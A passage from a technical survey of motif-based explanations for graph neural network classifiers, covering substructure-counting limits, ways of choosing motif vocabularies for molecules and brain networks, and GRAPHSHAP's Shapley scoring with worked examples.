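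The map also has to remove the information it is meant to remove. A classifier gave one of Sokol and Flach's photographs an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. When they filled all but one of the patches, each with its own average colour, the probability was still 77%, but when they used black it was 9%. Average colours leave the borders between patches visible and barely change a patch that was already nearly uniform. Black hides more, but it is a fair substitute only if the classifier does not associate black with any class.

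A problem like the average-colour one also arises with molecules. Deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group leaves two unattached oxygen atoms in the graph, and pooling still includes their vectors. A classifier that responds to the number of oxygen atoms could therefore return nearly the same output, even though the group is gone. Deleting the atoms as well would solve this, but it would also change the size of the molecule. Keeping the nodes makes sense in a brain network, because a region still exists after its connections are removed.

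### Two triangles and a six-node ring

The most serious objection to decoupling is that the vocabulary may include patterns that the classifier cannot detect. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, illustrate this limit with two graphs of six identical nodes, one made of two separate triangles and the other a single ring.

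Every node in both graphs has two neighbours. All nodes start with the same vector, so each receives the same two messages and computes the same new vector. Every later layer therefore also starts with identical vectors. Pooling then combines six copies of the same vector for each graph, so the outputs are equal for any trained weights and any number of layers.

Deleting a triangle can nevertheless change the output. The two-layer network from the background section gives these pooled values:

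| Graph | Pooled value |
|---|---|
| Six-node ring | 54 |
| Two triangles | 54 |
| Two triangles, after deleting all three edges of one triangle | 30 |
| Two triangles, after deleting any other three edges | 26 |

Removing the triangle lowers the value by 24, so a motif method would give the triangle a substantial score. But the network returns the same value for a graph with no triangles. The deletion lowers the value because three nodes lose their neighbours. Deleting three edges that do not form a triangle lowers it even more, by 28, and this kind of comparison is a useful control for motif scores. The triangle's score shows that its edges affect the output, but not whether the network recognises triangles.

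In the background section, the same network did separate the triangle with a tail from the square. Its pooled value after two layers equals the sum of (number of neighbours + 1)² over all nodes, so it distinguished the two graphs by their nodes' neighbour counts.

A different map tests the pattern separately from its edges. With the triangles' nodes numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, it replaces edges 1–2 and 4–5 with 1–4 and 2–5. This swap turns the two triangles into the ring, and every node keeps two neighbours. The output does not change, so the triangle scores 0 under the swap, compared with 24 under "remove".

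### The theory of counting patterns

The Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for telling graphs apart, describes this limit in general form. It colours each node by its features, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. If two graphs end up with different colour counts, they are different graphs. Standard message passing cannot distinguish any pair of graphs that this test fails to distinguish. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that adding layers does not help because the limit comes from the architecture.

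Real molecules can form such pairs. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, both with the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings joined by a bond. A chemist would name different rings in the two explanations, but a standard network must return the same output for both molecules.

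In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) worked out which patterns a network can count. They distinguish subgraph counts, which include every place where the pattern's edges occur, from induced counts, which exclude places where the same nodes have additional edges between them. A triangle therefore contains three paths of three nodes by subgraph count and none by induced count.

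Standard message passing provably cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. For every such pattern, there are two graphs that contain different numbers of induced copies but produce the same output. Message passing can count stars when the copies need not be induced, because that count depends only on how many neighbours each node has. For example, a node with four neighbours is the centre of four three-armed stars.

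In this theory, counting means returning different outputs for any two graphs with different counts, so a network fails if it gives even one such pair the same output. Trained networks can still approximate the counts. Chen, Villar and colleagues trained several networks to predict the number of triangles in random graphs. The best run of a graph isomorphism network had a squared error of 12% of the variance in the true counts. The error rose to 47% on random graphs whose nodes all have the same number of neighbours. For three-armed stars, the error was below 0.04% on both kinds of graph. The network probably estimated triangle counts from correlated quantities, such as the number of edges.

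### How much the limit matters for real molecules

Graphs that a standard network cannot tell apart are rare in chemical data. In *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025) ran the Weisfeiler–Leman test on seven molecular datasets, with atom types as the starting colours. Four rounds separated all 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity. Once the colours had settled, no confusable pairs remained in any of the datasets, one of which has more than half a million molecules.

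A network that can tell whole molecules apart may still fail to recognise a pattern in them. Pellizzoni and colleagues point out that a large enough network could memorise the correct pattern count for each training molecule and fail on new ones. They therefore also checked whether an atom's colour determines its surroundings. They prove that if ℓ rounds of colouring determine everything within k bonds of every atom, some network with ℓ layers can count all patterns that fit within that distance, and the network need not grow with the size of the molecules.

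A six-atom ring fits within three bonds of any of its atoms. In Mutagenicity, three rounds determine the surroundings within three bonds for 66% of atoms, and five rounds do so for 99.4%. Three rounds are enough for every atom in only 12% of the molecules, while five are enough in 95%. Extra layers cannot help distinguish the two triangles from the ring, but they do help with ordinary molecules, where differences between distant atoms help to tell nearby ones apart.

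Trained networks used this capacity well. On Mutagenicity, a simple network that Pellizzoni and colleagues trained specifically to count four patterns predicted the counts with an AUC between 0.87 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained to predict mutagenicity, however, learns to detect a ring only if that improves its predictions, and another feature that occurs with the ring may improve them just as much.

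The results are less favourable for motifs in the statistical sense, meaning patterns that occur more often than expected by chance. Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-Based Motif Estimation*, trained networks to predict how over-represented each of the eight connected patterns with three or four nodes is. For a pattern H in a graph G, the score before normalisation is

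$$Z(H,G)=\frac{C(H,G)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where C is the induced count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that count in randomly rewired versions of G. The rewiring preserves how many neighbours the nodes have, so a high score reflects structure beyond those numbers.

Most predictions were imprecise. Vieira and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if all eight scores had the right sign and fell within a set error. At an allowed error of 25%, their graph isomorphism network was right for all 349 test graphs from one generator of clustered networks, but for none of the 320 hexagonal lattices. It also failed on all 349 graphs with edges placed independently at random, though this is weaker evidence because such graphs have little over-representation beyond chance to predict.

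Predicting the scores directly worked better than predicting counts and then calculating the scores. On real networks, the median error was 52% to 80% lower, depending on the pattern. Vieira and colleagues argue that the proofs about counting do not necessarily apply to over-representation, since the difficulty depends on the random graphs used for comparison. They also stress that the impossibility result applies to particular pairs of graphs, so a graph neural network may still be able to count patterns in others.

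### Node identities and richer architectures

The proof for the two triangles and the ring depends on the nodes being identical. Suppose every node has a unique label, and the network passes the labels along the edges for three steps. A node in a triangle gets its own label back, once from each direction. In a six-node ring, no label can return to its starting point in three steps. A network that checks whether nodes get their own labels back after three steps can therefore detect triangles.

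Gonon and colleagues prove that, for graphs of a fixed size, a broad family of message-passing networks with distinguishable nodes can approximate any function that does not depend on node order. The result covers both random and permanent labels. Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro (2024), in *Counting Graph Substructures with Graph Neural Networks*, prove that networks can learn to count cycles and cliques (groups of nodes all connected to one another). Pellizzoni and colleagues list this paper among those that use random node features.

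This reply is strong for the brain classifier that Perotti and colleagues study, because its node features already give each region a permanent label. One step of summing neighbours' labels gives each region a vector that lists exactly which regions it connects to, so nothing in principle prevents the network from detecting any motif between named regions. The reply is weaker for molecules, where a random label has no chemical meaning, and Gonon and colleagues note that random features may make networks generalise less well.

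Labelling one node at a time is not enough to detect every cycle through that node. *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023) adds a central node to both the pair of triangles and the ring, and connects it to all six other nodes. The ring version then has cycles of five nodes through the centre, and the triangle version has none. Labelling the centre does not let the network distinguish the two versions, because every other node is connected to the centre in the same way. Labelling an outer node instead lets the network detect whether that node is in a triangle.

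Other architectures examine groups of nodes directly. Chen, Villar and colleagues apply a more powerful model to the small neighbourhood around each node. This reduced the error in counting triangles to about 0.02% of the variance. Higher-order networks store a vector for every ordered group of k nodes and can count any pattern with up to k nodes. With k = 3, a brain network of 110 regions needs about 1.3 million vectors.

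These results concern what a network can detect. A classifier with node labels or a richer architecture may recognise a triangle, or it may rely on one of the triangle's edges, and a removal score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Describing behaviour and explaining computation

Whether the objection matters depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe how the output changes when the graph changes or how the layers produce that output. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for the first purpose and ask only that an explanation match the classifier's behaviour near the input. Perotti and colleagues argue that a method should ignore the classifier's internal workings, which also makes sense for that purpose.

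"Deleting this triangle lowers the pooled value by 24" is true of the two-layer network, whether or not the network can detect triangles. Saying "the network found a triangle" makes a false claim about what this network computes.

An explanation of a network's computation needs terms that correspond to something in its layers. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) shows that a node's vector can contain at most the information in its computation tree, which lists the node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, with one step per layer. Every such tree is the same in the two triangles and the ring, so an explanation built from trees would correctly be identical for both graphs. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) works with subtrees of these trees. However, readers usually want to see an actual piece of a molecule, and one tree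 can match several different pieces, which makes it harder to ground the explanation in the molecule.

| Question about the classifier | Suitable vocabulary | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if someone alters this structure? | Any structures, as long as the map defines the altered graphs | Queries on those graphs |
| Does the classifier respond to the pattern itself? | Patterns that the architecture can distinguish | Queries on graphs that differ in the pattern but match in simpler properties, such as numbers of neighbours |
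| How do the layers produce the output? | Computation trees, messages and other units that the layers use | Access to the layers, and tests that alter their values |

Even a positive answer about the pattern itself should be interpreted carefully, because a swap that breaks one pattern can create another or, in a molecule, join atoms that rarely bond.

None of these vocabularies is enough for a neuroscientist who wants to learn about the brain rather than the classifier. The brain classifier of Perotti and colleagues was right for 68.5% of test cases, while labelling everyone in the dataset as typically developed would be right for about 54%. A motif that strongly affects this classifier suggests a reasonable hypothesis about autism, but researchers would have to test it on the scans themselves.

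## Choosing the motifs

GRAPHSHAP accepts any list of motifs, so someone has to supply one. Perotti and colleagues suggest asking a domain expert for hypotheses to test, or mining a dataset for patterns that are frequent or distinguish the classes. A program can also cut each graph into pieces by a fixed rule, or list every possible small shape. The choice of motifs limits what an explanation can express, even for a molecule with nine atoms.

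### Nitrobenzene under two vocabularies

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached to one of them. Without hydrogen atoms, its graph has nine nodes and nine edges: six bonds in the ring, one carbon–nitrogen bond and two nitrogen–oxygen bonds.

MotifExplainer's cycle rule treats every cycle and every edge outside a cycle as a motif. Yu and Gao also merge cycles that share more than two nodes. For nitrobenzene, the rule produces the ring and three individual bonds, splitting the nitro group because it contains no cycle. If the motifs instead come from a list of functional groups that includes the benzene ring and the nitro group, the nitrogen and both oxygens stay together, but the carbon–nitrogen bond belongs to neither motif.

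Two toy classifiers illustrate the consequences. Both return 0.9 if the graph contains a certain structure and 0.1 otherwise. For the nitro classifier, the structure is a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. For the carbon–nitrogen classifier, it is a carbon–nitrogen bond. The table gives the drop in each classifier's output when the bonds of one motif are deleted.

| Motif | Vocabulary | Nitro classifier | Carbon–nitrogen classifier |
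|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Both | 0 | 0 |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | Cycle rule | 0 | 0.8 |
| First nitrogen–oxygen bond | Cycle rule | 0.8 | 0 |
| Second nitrogen–oxygen bond | Cycle rule | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nitro group | Functional groups | 0.8 | 0 |

The cycle rule explains the nitro classifier with two equally scored bonds, which the reader has to recognise as a nitro group, whereas the functional-group list names the group directly. The cycle rule does better for the carbon–nitrogen classifier, because every motif on the functional-group list scores 0 even though the output depends entirely on one bond. If that bond were added to the nitro motif, the motif would score 0.8 for both classifiers, and the reader could no longer use the explanation to tell them apart.

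Yu and Gao report that MotifExplainer selected the individual bonds that make up amino and nitro groups in mutagenic molecules, although their rules for extracting motifs include neither group. They conclude that the method can discover motifs, but a person still had to recognise the groups in the drawings, as with any edge explanation. Yu and Gao recommend BRICS or RECAP for molecules, but the motif lists whose sizes they report contain only cycles and edges.

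They also compared these motifs with edges, using learned attention weights to select both. On Mutagenicity, they kept about 30% of each molecule's edges and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. It fell by an average of 0.031 when the method selected motifs and 0.166 when it selected edges, so motifs preserved the predictions much better.

On BA-2Motifs, motifs identified the planted edges with 100% accuracy, against 93.4% for edges, but this is weak evidence for motifs. The graphs have 25 nodes and about 25.5 edges on average. The planted shape has five or six edges, and one more attaches it to the rest of the graph. That leaves 19 edges for the other 20 nodes, just enough to connect them without forming a cycle. Every cycle therefore belongs to the planted shape, so a program could find the shape without querying the classifier.

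### Three ways to fragment a molecule

Chemists have several established ways to divide a molecule. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces substructure-mask explanation (SME), a method built around three of them.

| Scheme | Pieces | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS | Fragments left after cutting 16 types of bond, chosen so that chemists could plausibly rejoin them | Building new molecules from high-scoring fragments |
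| Murcko | A scaffold, made up of the rings and the chains that link them, and the side chains | Together with BRICS, finding the most influential part of a molecule |
| Functional groups | Matches to 33 common groups in the chemistry software RDKit | Comparing average effects across a dataset and choosing replacements |

Wu and colleagues recommend using all three to examine a single molecule closely. The Murcko scheme divides nitrobenzene into the ring and the nitro group.

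Each of their models averages ten graph neural networks trained from different random starting weights. On test molecules, the water solubility model explained 92.7% of the variance. The other three had AUCs of 0.901 for mutagenicity, 0.862 for heart toxicity, and 0.919 for passage from the blood into the brain.

To score a fragment, SME sets the final vectors of its atoms to zero just before pooling and subtracts the new output from the original one. By that stage the atoms have already exchanged messages, so the remaining vectors still carry information from the masked atoms. In the triangle with a tail from the background section, the nodes end with the values 10, 10, 12 and 6. Masking node 4 at the pooling step lowers the total by 6, while deleting it before the first layer lowers the total by 11, from 38 to 27. With SME, the network never processes a molecule with missing atoms, but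 in cases like this one the score misses part of the fragment's influence.

SME has trouble with molecules that contain several toxic groups. One of Wu and colleagues' examples contains an aromatic nitro group, an aromatic amino group and a quinone, all known causes of mutagenicity. The amino group scores only 0.003 because the other two groups keep the prediction close to 1 when it is removed. The same problem arises with the either-edge classifier from an earlier section.

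In two other molecules, the nitro and amino groups scored close to 0 and the benzene ring scored high. The known toxic patterns are nitro and amino groups attached to an aromatic ring, so masking the ring removes all of these patterns at once. Wu and colleagues note that an amino group poses no mutagenic risk alone but a high risk when attached to a benzene ring. A motif list that keeps each functional group whole can therefore still split a toxic pattern into separate motifs.

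Their remedy is to mask random combinations of fragments, up to 100 combinations of BRICS fragments and 100 of Murcko fragments per molecule. Three fragments have 7 possible combinations and seven fragments have 127, so the method masks only a sample of the combinations in larger molecules. In the few chosen molecules that Wu and colleagues examined, the combinations recovered every known toxic group.

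In one molecule used for comparison, which has a nitro group and several fused aromatic rings, SME found both structures. Of the earlier methods, SubgraphX had highlighted a single benzene ring, and GNNExplainer and PGExplainer had highlighted scattered bonds. The results for the other methods came from an earlier publication, so the methods may have been explaining different classifiers.

The functional-group scores predicted how the classifier responds to changes in a molecule. Wu and colleagues replaced a methyl group in one molecule with 17 other groups, and the predicted solubilities closely followed the groups' average scores (a rank correlation of 0.882, where 1 is perfect agreement). Published laboratory measurements of heart toxicity also gave some support. Adding a carboxyl group (average score −0.465) to one compound raised the concentration needed to block half the activity of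 a heart channel from 0.8 to 76.8 micromolar, which makes the compound much safer. Adding an amide group (average score −0.069) raised it to 17.1 micromolar. Wu and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't provide an error rate.

A fragment's score in one molecule may not carry over to another. When Wu and colleagues assembled new molecules entirely from fragments that had scored as non-toxic, the classifier still labeled some of the molecules toxic. Using only the 20% of fragments with the strongest scores reduced the problem.

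An expert's list of motifs can expose a mistake in the classifier, because the score of each named group can be compared with what experts know about it. Toxicologists regard the isocyanate group as a cause of mutagenicity, but SME always gave it a negative score. Only ten molecules in the dataset contained the group. Nine were in the training set, and seven of those were non-toxic. The classifier misclassified the tenth, which was toxic.

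Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation limited to a list of chemically meaningful fragments may also hide any meaningless pattern the network has learned from a flaw in the data. Comparing the fragment scores with edge scores is a sensible check.

### Mining patterns from the data

Frequent-subgraph mining searches for connected patterns that occur in more than a chosen share of the graphs. Such patterns, like carbon rings in the Mutagenicity dataset, may not distinguish the classes. A discriminative version instead searches for patterns that are common in one class and rare in the other. Both methods have to test many candidate patterns against many graphs.

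For brain networks, Lanciano and colleagues search instead for a contrast subgraph, a set of regions with many connections among them in one group of people and few in the other. They first compute $w^A(u,v)$, the share of people in group A whose networks connect regions u and v, and likewise $w^B(u,v)$ for group B. They then look for the set of regions S that maximises

$$\delta(S)=\sum_{u,v\in S}\bigl(w^A(u,v)-w^B(u,v)-\alpha\bigr)$$

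where the sum runs over all pairs in S. The number α is a charge for every pair, which keeps the set small.

Suppose regions 1, 2 and 4 are all connected to one another in everyone in group A and in nobody in group B. With α = 0.8, each of the three pairs contributes 1 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6. Region 5 is connected to all three throughout group A, but also to one of them throughout group B. Adding it brings two more pairs worth 0.2 and one worth −0.8, and the total falls to 0.2, so the smaller set is better. With α = 0.5, the three regions score 1.5 and the four score 2, so the larger set is better.

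Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Lanciano and colleagues used an approximate algorithm that took less than 30 seconds on each of their datasets.

Lanciano and colleagues' data on 101 children make a good case for looking beyond single edges. On average, each brain region had almost the same number of connections in the autistic and the typically developed children, and no single connection differed much between the groups. A contrast subgraph of 15 regions adds up many small differences. These regions form 105 pairs, and Lanciano and colleagues propose that a child with more than 62 of these pairs connected is probably autistic. The regions lie in the striatum and the limbic cortex, where earlier research had found unusually strong connections in autistic children.

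Lanciano and colleagues derived the rule from a plot of the same 101 children it describes. They also state that their classification experiment used the same features as their plots. If they chose the regions using all the children, including those in the test sets, the 86% accuracy given in the background section is too high. Accuracy was lower on larger and more varied groups, at 72% for 237 adolescents and 63% for 838 male participants, but still higher than that of the four competing methods.

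A contrast subgraph is a set of nodes, but GRAPHSHAP's motifs must be sets of edges. A user could enter all 105 pairs of its nodes as one motif, or only the pairs that differ clearly between the groups. The contrast subgraph is also found using the diagnoses, so a classifier that is often wrong may not use it. Running the same search on the classifier's predictions instead would give candidate motifs that are closer to what the classifier does.

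### Every small shape

Graphlets need neither an expert nor labels. There are 2 connected shapes on three nodes (the path and the triangle), 6 on four, 21 on five, 112 on six and 853 on seven, so most lists stop at four or five nodes. *Surrogate explanations for role discovery on graphs* also distinguishes the positions within each shape, called orbits. In a three-node path, for example, the two ends share one orbit and the middle node has another.

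Nitrobenzene contains 11 connected groups of three atoms, and all of them are paths. By shape alone, the nitro group is the same as three neighbouring carbons in the ring. Adding atom types separates them:

| Path | Occurrences in nitrobenzene |
|---|---|
| Carbon–carbon–carbon | 6 |
| Carbon–carbon–nitrogen | 2 |
| Carbon–nitrogen–oxygen | 2 |
| Oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen | 1 |

The last row is the nitro group. But a list of motifs with at most five nodes cannot include the benzene ring, which has six. The ring would appear as overlapping paths, which chemists would find hard to read.

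The number of motifs grows even faster in brain networks, where triangles on different regions count as different motifs. A network with 110 regions has 215,820 possible triangles. A user has to either group them by shape, which discards the identities of the regions, or select some of them by mining.

### Matching, overlap and size

Once the patterns are listed, a program has to find each one in each graph. This task, called subgraph isomorphism, involves assigning every node of the pattern to a different node of the graph so that every edge of the pattern falls on an edge of the graph. Trying every assignment of a six-atom ring to a 30-atom molecule takes 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25, or about 428 million, checks. The search finds each six-atom ring 12 times, because the pattern can start at any of the six atoms and run in either direction.

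The problem is NP-hard when the pattern can be of any size. Practical algorithms do much better on molecules by discarding an assignment as soon as an atom type or a bond fails to match. When each node has a unique identity, there is only one assignment to check.

Motifs on a list can overlap. Naphthalene has two six-atom rings that share two atoms and the bond between them. Yu and Gao's rule keeps the rings separate because it merges cycles only if they share more than two nodes. Deleting the first ring's six bonds also deletes one of the second ring's bonds, so the effect of removing one ring includes damage to the other. The rule also prevents the fused pair from being a single motif, although Wu and colleagues list fused aromatic rings among the toxic patterns.

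Cutting a molecule into separate pieces avoids overlap but restricts each atom to one piece. *Subgrapher*, a system that recognises chemical structures in images, allows its substructures to overlap.

Even programs that follow the same cycle rule can produce different motif vocabularies. A graph can have a huge number of cycles, so programs usually compute a cycle basis, a small set from which all the others can be built. A square with one diagonal has three cycles, the square and two triangles, and any two of them form a basis. If the basis consists of the two triangles, they share two nodes and remain separate motifs. If it consists of the square and one triangle, they share three nodes and merge into a single motif.

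Yu and Gao report how many motifs their rule found in five datasets, and how long the extraction took:

| Dataset | Graphs | Motifs in the list | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | 148 | 103 |
| NCI1 (tested against cancer cells) | 4,110 molecules | 296 | 90 |
| PTC (tested for causing cancer in rats) | 344 molecules | 55 | 0.9 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 networks of film actors | 377 | 33 |
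| PROTEINS | 1,113 proteins | 1,584 | 19 |

Extracting the motifs takes little computation, but the list for proteins is longer than the dataset, so a reader could hardly use it to understand a class. Exact Shapley values also take too much computation when the list is long, so GRAPHSHAP has to approximate them.

Experts' lists vary just as widely. SME uses 33 functional groups, while *Subgrapher* uses 1,534, plus 27 carbon backbones. According to *Pharmacophoric-constrained heterogeneous graph transformer model for molecular property prediction*, MGSSL adds rules to BRICS to control the number of different fragments. A short list is easier to read and gives more examples of each motif, but it is more likely to leave out the one that matters. In their analysis of whole datasets, Wu and colleagues ignored groups that occurred fewer than ten times.

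### When patterns do not repeat

All these vocabularies depend on the same pattern occurring in many graphs or in many places. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that this doesn't hold in large graphs with detailed node attributes. In a citation network, for example, each node may have more than a thousand features describing the text of a paper, so two groups of papers with the same links will almost never have features that match exactly. With continuous features, it isn't even clear what should count as a match.

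Their method, GnnXemplar, replaces motifs with representative nodes, called exemplars. It was designed for node classification:

1. For each node, find the k nodes with the most similar vectors inside the network, among those with the same predicted class.
2. Treat a node as covering every node that has it among its k nearest. Choose exemplars one at a time, each time taking the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered.
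3. For each exemplar, give a language model summaries of nodes that the exemplar covers and of nodes that it doesn't. The language model writes a short program that returns true for the first kind and false for the second.
4. Test the program on other nodes, return its mistakes to the language model, and repeat. Then have the language model translate the program into plain English.

The explanation of a class is the list of its exemplars' rules, and a node fits the class if it satisfies any of them. Armgaan and colleagues compared GnnXemplar with three methods that search for characteristic subgraphs. Fidelity in their table is the share of test nodes for which the rule agrees with the classifier.

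| Dataset | Features per node | GNNInterpreter | GCNeuron | GLGExplainer | GnnXemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | 1,433 | not applicable | 0.51 | no formula | 0.83 |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no formula | 0.92 |
| WikiCS | 300 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.78 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 128 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.84 |
| Amazon-ratings | 300 | not applicable | 0.56 | no formula | 0.82 |
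| Questions | 301 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory | 0.92 |
| Minesweeper | 7 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| BA-Shapes | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

"Not applicable" means that GNNInterpreter produced subgraphs, but they could not be matched to nodes with continuous features. "No formula" means that GLGExplainer produced no rule. The three methods returned a usable rule in only 10 of 24 cases, and none of these rules did much better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss.

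This is good evidence that exact matching fails on such data, but weaker evidence about motifs in general. The three methods were built to classify whole graphs, so Armgaan and colleagues applied them to nodes by cutting out each node's neighbourhood and giving it that node's label. The results on BA-Shapes suggest that this conversion caused part of the failure. The three methods scored 0.5 or less there, even though the dataset has no node features and its patterns repeat exactly, in 80 copies of the same house shape. Its classes depend on whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, and a rule that only checks whether the neighbourhood contains a house cannot tell these positions apart.

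GnnXemplar's summaries for the language model also include information that a motif list lacks, namely the classes that the classifier predicted for each node's neighbours. Papers in a citation network mostly cite others on the same topic, so these classes are a strong clue to the node's own predicted class. High fidelity therefore shows that the rule imitates the classifier well, but gives much less evidence of how the classifier arrived at its predictions.

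These rules can still be useful for finding errors. In the Questions dataset, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but the rule for inactive users described the opposite pattern. When Armgaan and colleagues looked at examples, they found that the classifier had wrongly labelled the neighbours as inactive too. (They also found that people generally preferred the written rules to drawings of subgraphs.)

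This problem affects molecules and brain networks much less. Molecules contain only a few types of atom, so their fragments repeat exactly. Brain regions have fixed identities, so there is no need to search for matching patterns. For social or financial networks with detailed attributes, a motif list needs approximate matching or a vocabulary that also covers attributes.

### Choosing motifs by their effect on the classifier

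A list of motifs can also come from the classifier's behaviour. Soós, Güven and colleagues, in *Determining motif explanations for learning on graphs*, tested ways to measure the explanatory power of a single motif. They find every occurrence of the motif in a graph, join these into one "covering subgraph", and run the classifier separately on that subgraph and on the rest of the graph. Keeping a good motif should shift the prediction in the expected direction, and the rest of the graph should have little effect.

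They tried this on 4,112 molecules from a dataset about inhibiting HIV, with three networks and two arbitrarily chosen motifs. The first motif occurred in 2,977 molecules and the second in 1,661. Neither motif was a convincing explanation. In the network with the largest effects, keeping only the first motif lowered the predicted probability by 0.040 for molecules that inhibit HIV and by 0.047 for those that don't. A motif that helped the network distinguish the two classes should have affected the predictions for them differently.

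The covering subgraph of the first motif contained 21 of the average molecule's 28 atoms. A small pattern can therefore be short to describe but still cover most of a molecule if it occurs throughout.

Testing every possible motif in this way is infeasible, so *Determining graphlet explanations for machine learning on graphs* (Soós, Nápoles and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a set of candidate motifs, keeps those that score best, and varies and recombines them to make new candidates. Motifs score higher if their covering subgraph is small and preserves the prediction, and lower if the rest of the graph also preserves it; their frequency does not directly affect the score.

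This search can find a pattern that no expert would have listed, including a meaningless one that the classifier picked up from flawed data, and a reader may not recognise the result. Soós and colleagues report that it gives better explanations than existing methods with three neural networks, but they tested it on two artificial datasets, so it is not yet clear whether the motifs it finds in real molecules would mean anything to a chemist.

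## Scoring motifs by masking them

Once a list of motifs exists, each motif needs a number for its effect on the prediction. GRAPHSHAP, which Perotti and colleagues presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2023, computes this number by querying the classifier with different combinations of motifs masked. (The similarly named GraphSHAP-IQ, from *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), is a different method that scores nodes.)

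### The algorithm

GRAPHSHAP takes a graph G whose nodes have fixed identities, a classifier B that returns the probability of class 1, a list of m motifs, and one of the two masking rules, "remove" or "toggle". The computation has four steps:

1. List every subset S of the motifs, from the empty set to the full list.
2. For each subset, mask its motifs to obtain the altered graph $G_S$, and record the output $B(G_S)$.
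3. For each motif $M_i$ and each subset S without it, compute how much the output falls when the program masks $M_i$ as well.
4. Average these differences with the Shapley weights.

$$\xi(M_i)=\sum_{S\not\ni M_i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(B(G_S)-B(G_{S\cup\{M_i\}})\bigr)$$

The subsets can be drawn as a lattice, with a line joining any two subsets that differ by one motif. Each line corresponds to one difference from step 3. Ten motifs give 1,024 subsets and 5,120 lines, or 512 differences per motif.

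"Remove" only deletes edges, while "toggle" also adds the edges that a masked motif is missing. "Toggle" first combines the edges of all masked motifs into one set, so an edge that belongs to two of them flips only once. Flipping it once per motif would return it to its original state.

A positive score means that masking the motif tends to lower the probability of class 1, so the motif's current state supports class 1. A negative score means that it supports class 0. What "current state" means under "toggle" depends on how much of the motif the graph contains:

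| Edges of the motif in the graph | Effect of "toggle" | Meaning of a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| All | Deletes the motif | Its presence supports class 1 |
| None | Adds the motif | Its absence supports class 1 |
| Some | Deletes those edges and adds the others | The present mixture of edges and gaps supports class 1 |

The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the original graph and its output with every motif masked. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) lists this property, called efficiency, among the four axioms that together determine the Shapley value. The total is usually smaller than the prediction. If the classifier returns 0.9 for the original graph and 0.85 with all motifs masked, the scores add up to only 0.05.

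### An error in the printed weights

The weights that Perotti and colleagues print differ from the standard ones. For ten motifs, the weights of one motif's differences should add up to 1, but theirs add up to 0.36.

Their pseudocode has a different problem. It multiplies by a binomial coefficient (the number of subsets of a given size) where the formula divides by it. With ten motifs, the weights for one motif would then add up to 167,960. One reported score, about 0.02, would require an average difference of about one ten-millionth, so the experiments almost certainly used other weights.

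A program can catch both errors by comparing the sum of the scores with the total masking effect, which it has already computed. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) uses the Shapley axioms in this way to test its program. The worked examples below use the standard weights.

### Two triangles that share an edge

Suppose triangle A joins nodes 1, 2 and 3, and triangle B joins nodes 2, 3 and 4. They share edge 2–3. The masking rule is "remove", and the classifier gives these outputs:

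| Masked motifs | Edges left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | 0.9 |
| A | 2–4, 3–4 | 0.4 |
| B | 1–2, 1–3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | None | 0.3 |

Masking A lowers the output by 0.5 if B is present and by 0.3 if B is also masked. With two motifs, each difference has a weight of ½, so A scores 0.4. Masking B lowers the output by 0.3 if A is present and by 0.1 if A is also masked, so B scores 0.2. The scores add up to 0.6, which is the drop in output from 0.9 to 0.3 when both motifs are masked.

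Masking either triangle first also removes edge 2–3, which the two share, so the fall of 0.5 from masking triangle A includes damage to triangle B. All four outputs would fit a model in which each edge contributes independently, with a base of 0.3, plus 0.3 from A's own two edges, 0.1 from B's own two edges and 0.2 from the shared edge. The Shapley value gives each triangle half of the shared edge's 0.2, so A scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and B scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

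A classifier that does not use edge 2–3 can produce the same four outputs by adding 0.3 for A's own edges, 0.1 for B's own edges, and a bonus of 0.2 if both pairs are present. GRAPHSHAP cannot distinguish these two classifiers because no query deletes only edge 2–3. Such a query would distinguish them, since the first classifier would return 0.7 and the second 0.9.

The user can also list the shared edge as a separate motif and leave only the other two edges in each triangle's motif. With the first classifier, the scores are then 0.3 for A's edges, 0.1 for B's edges and 0.2 for the shared edge. With the second, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

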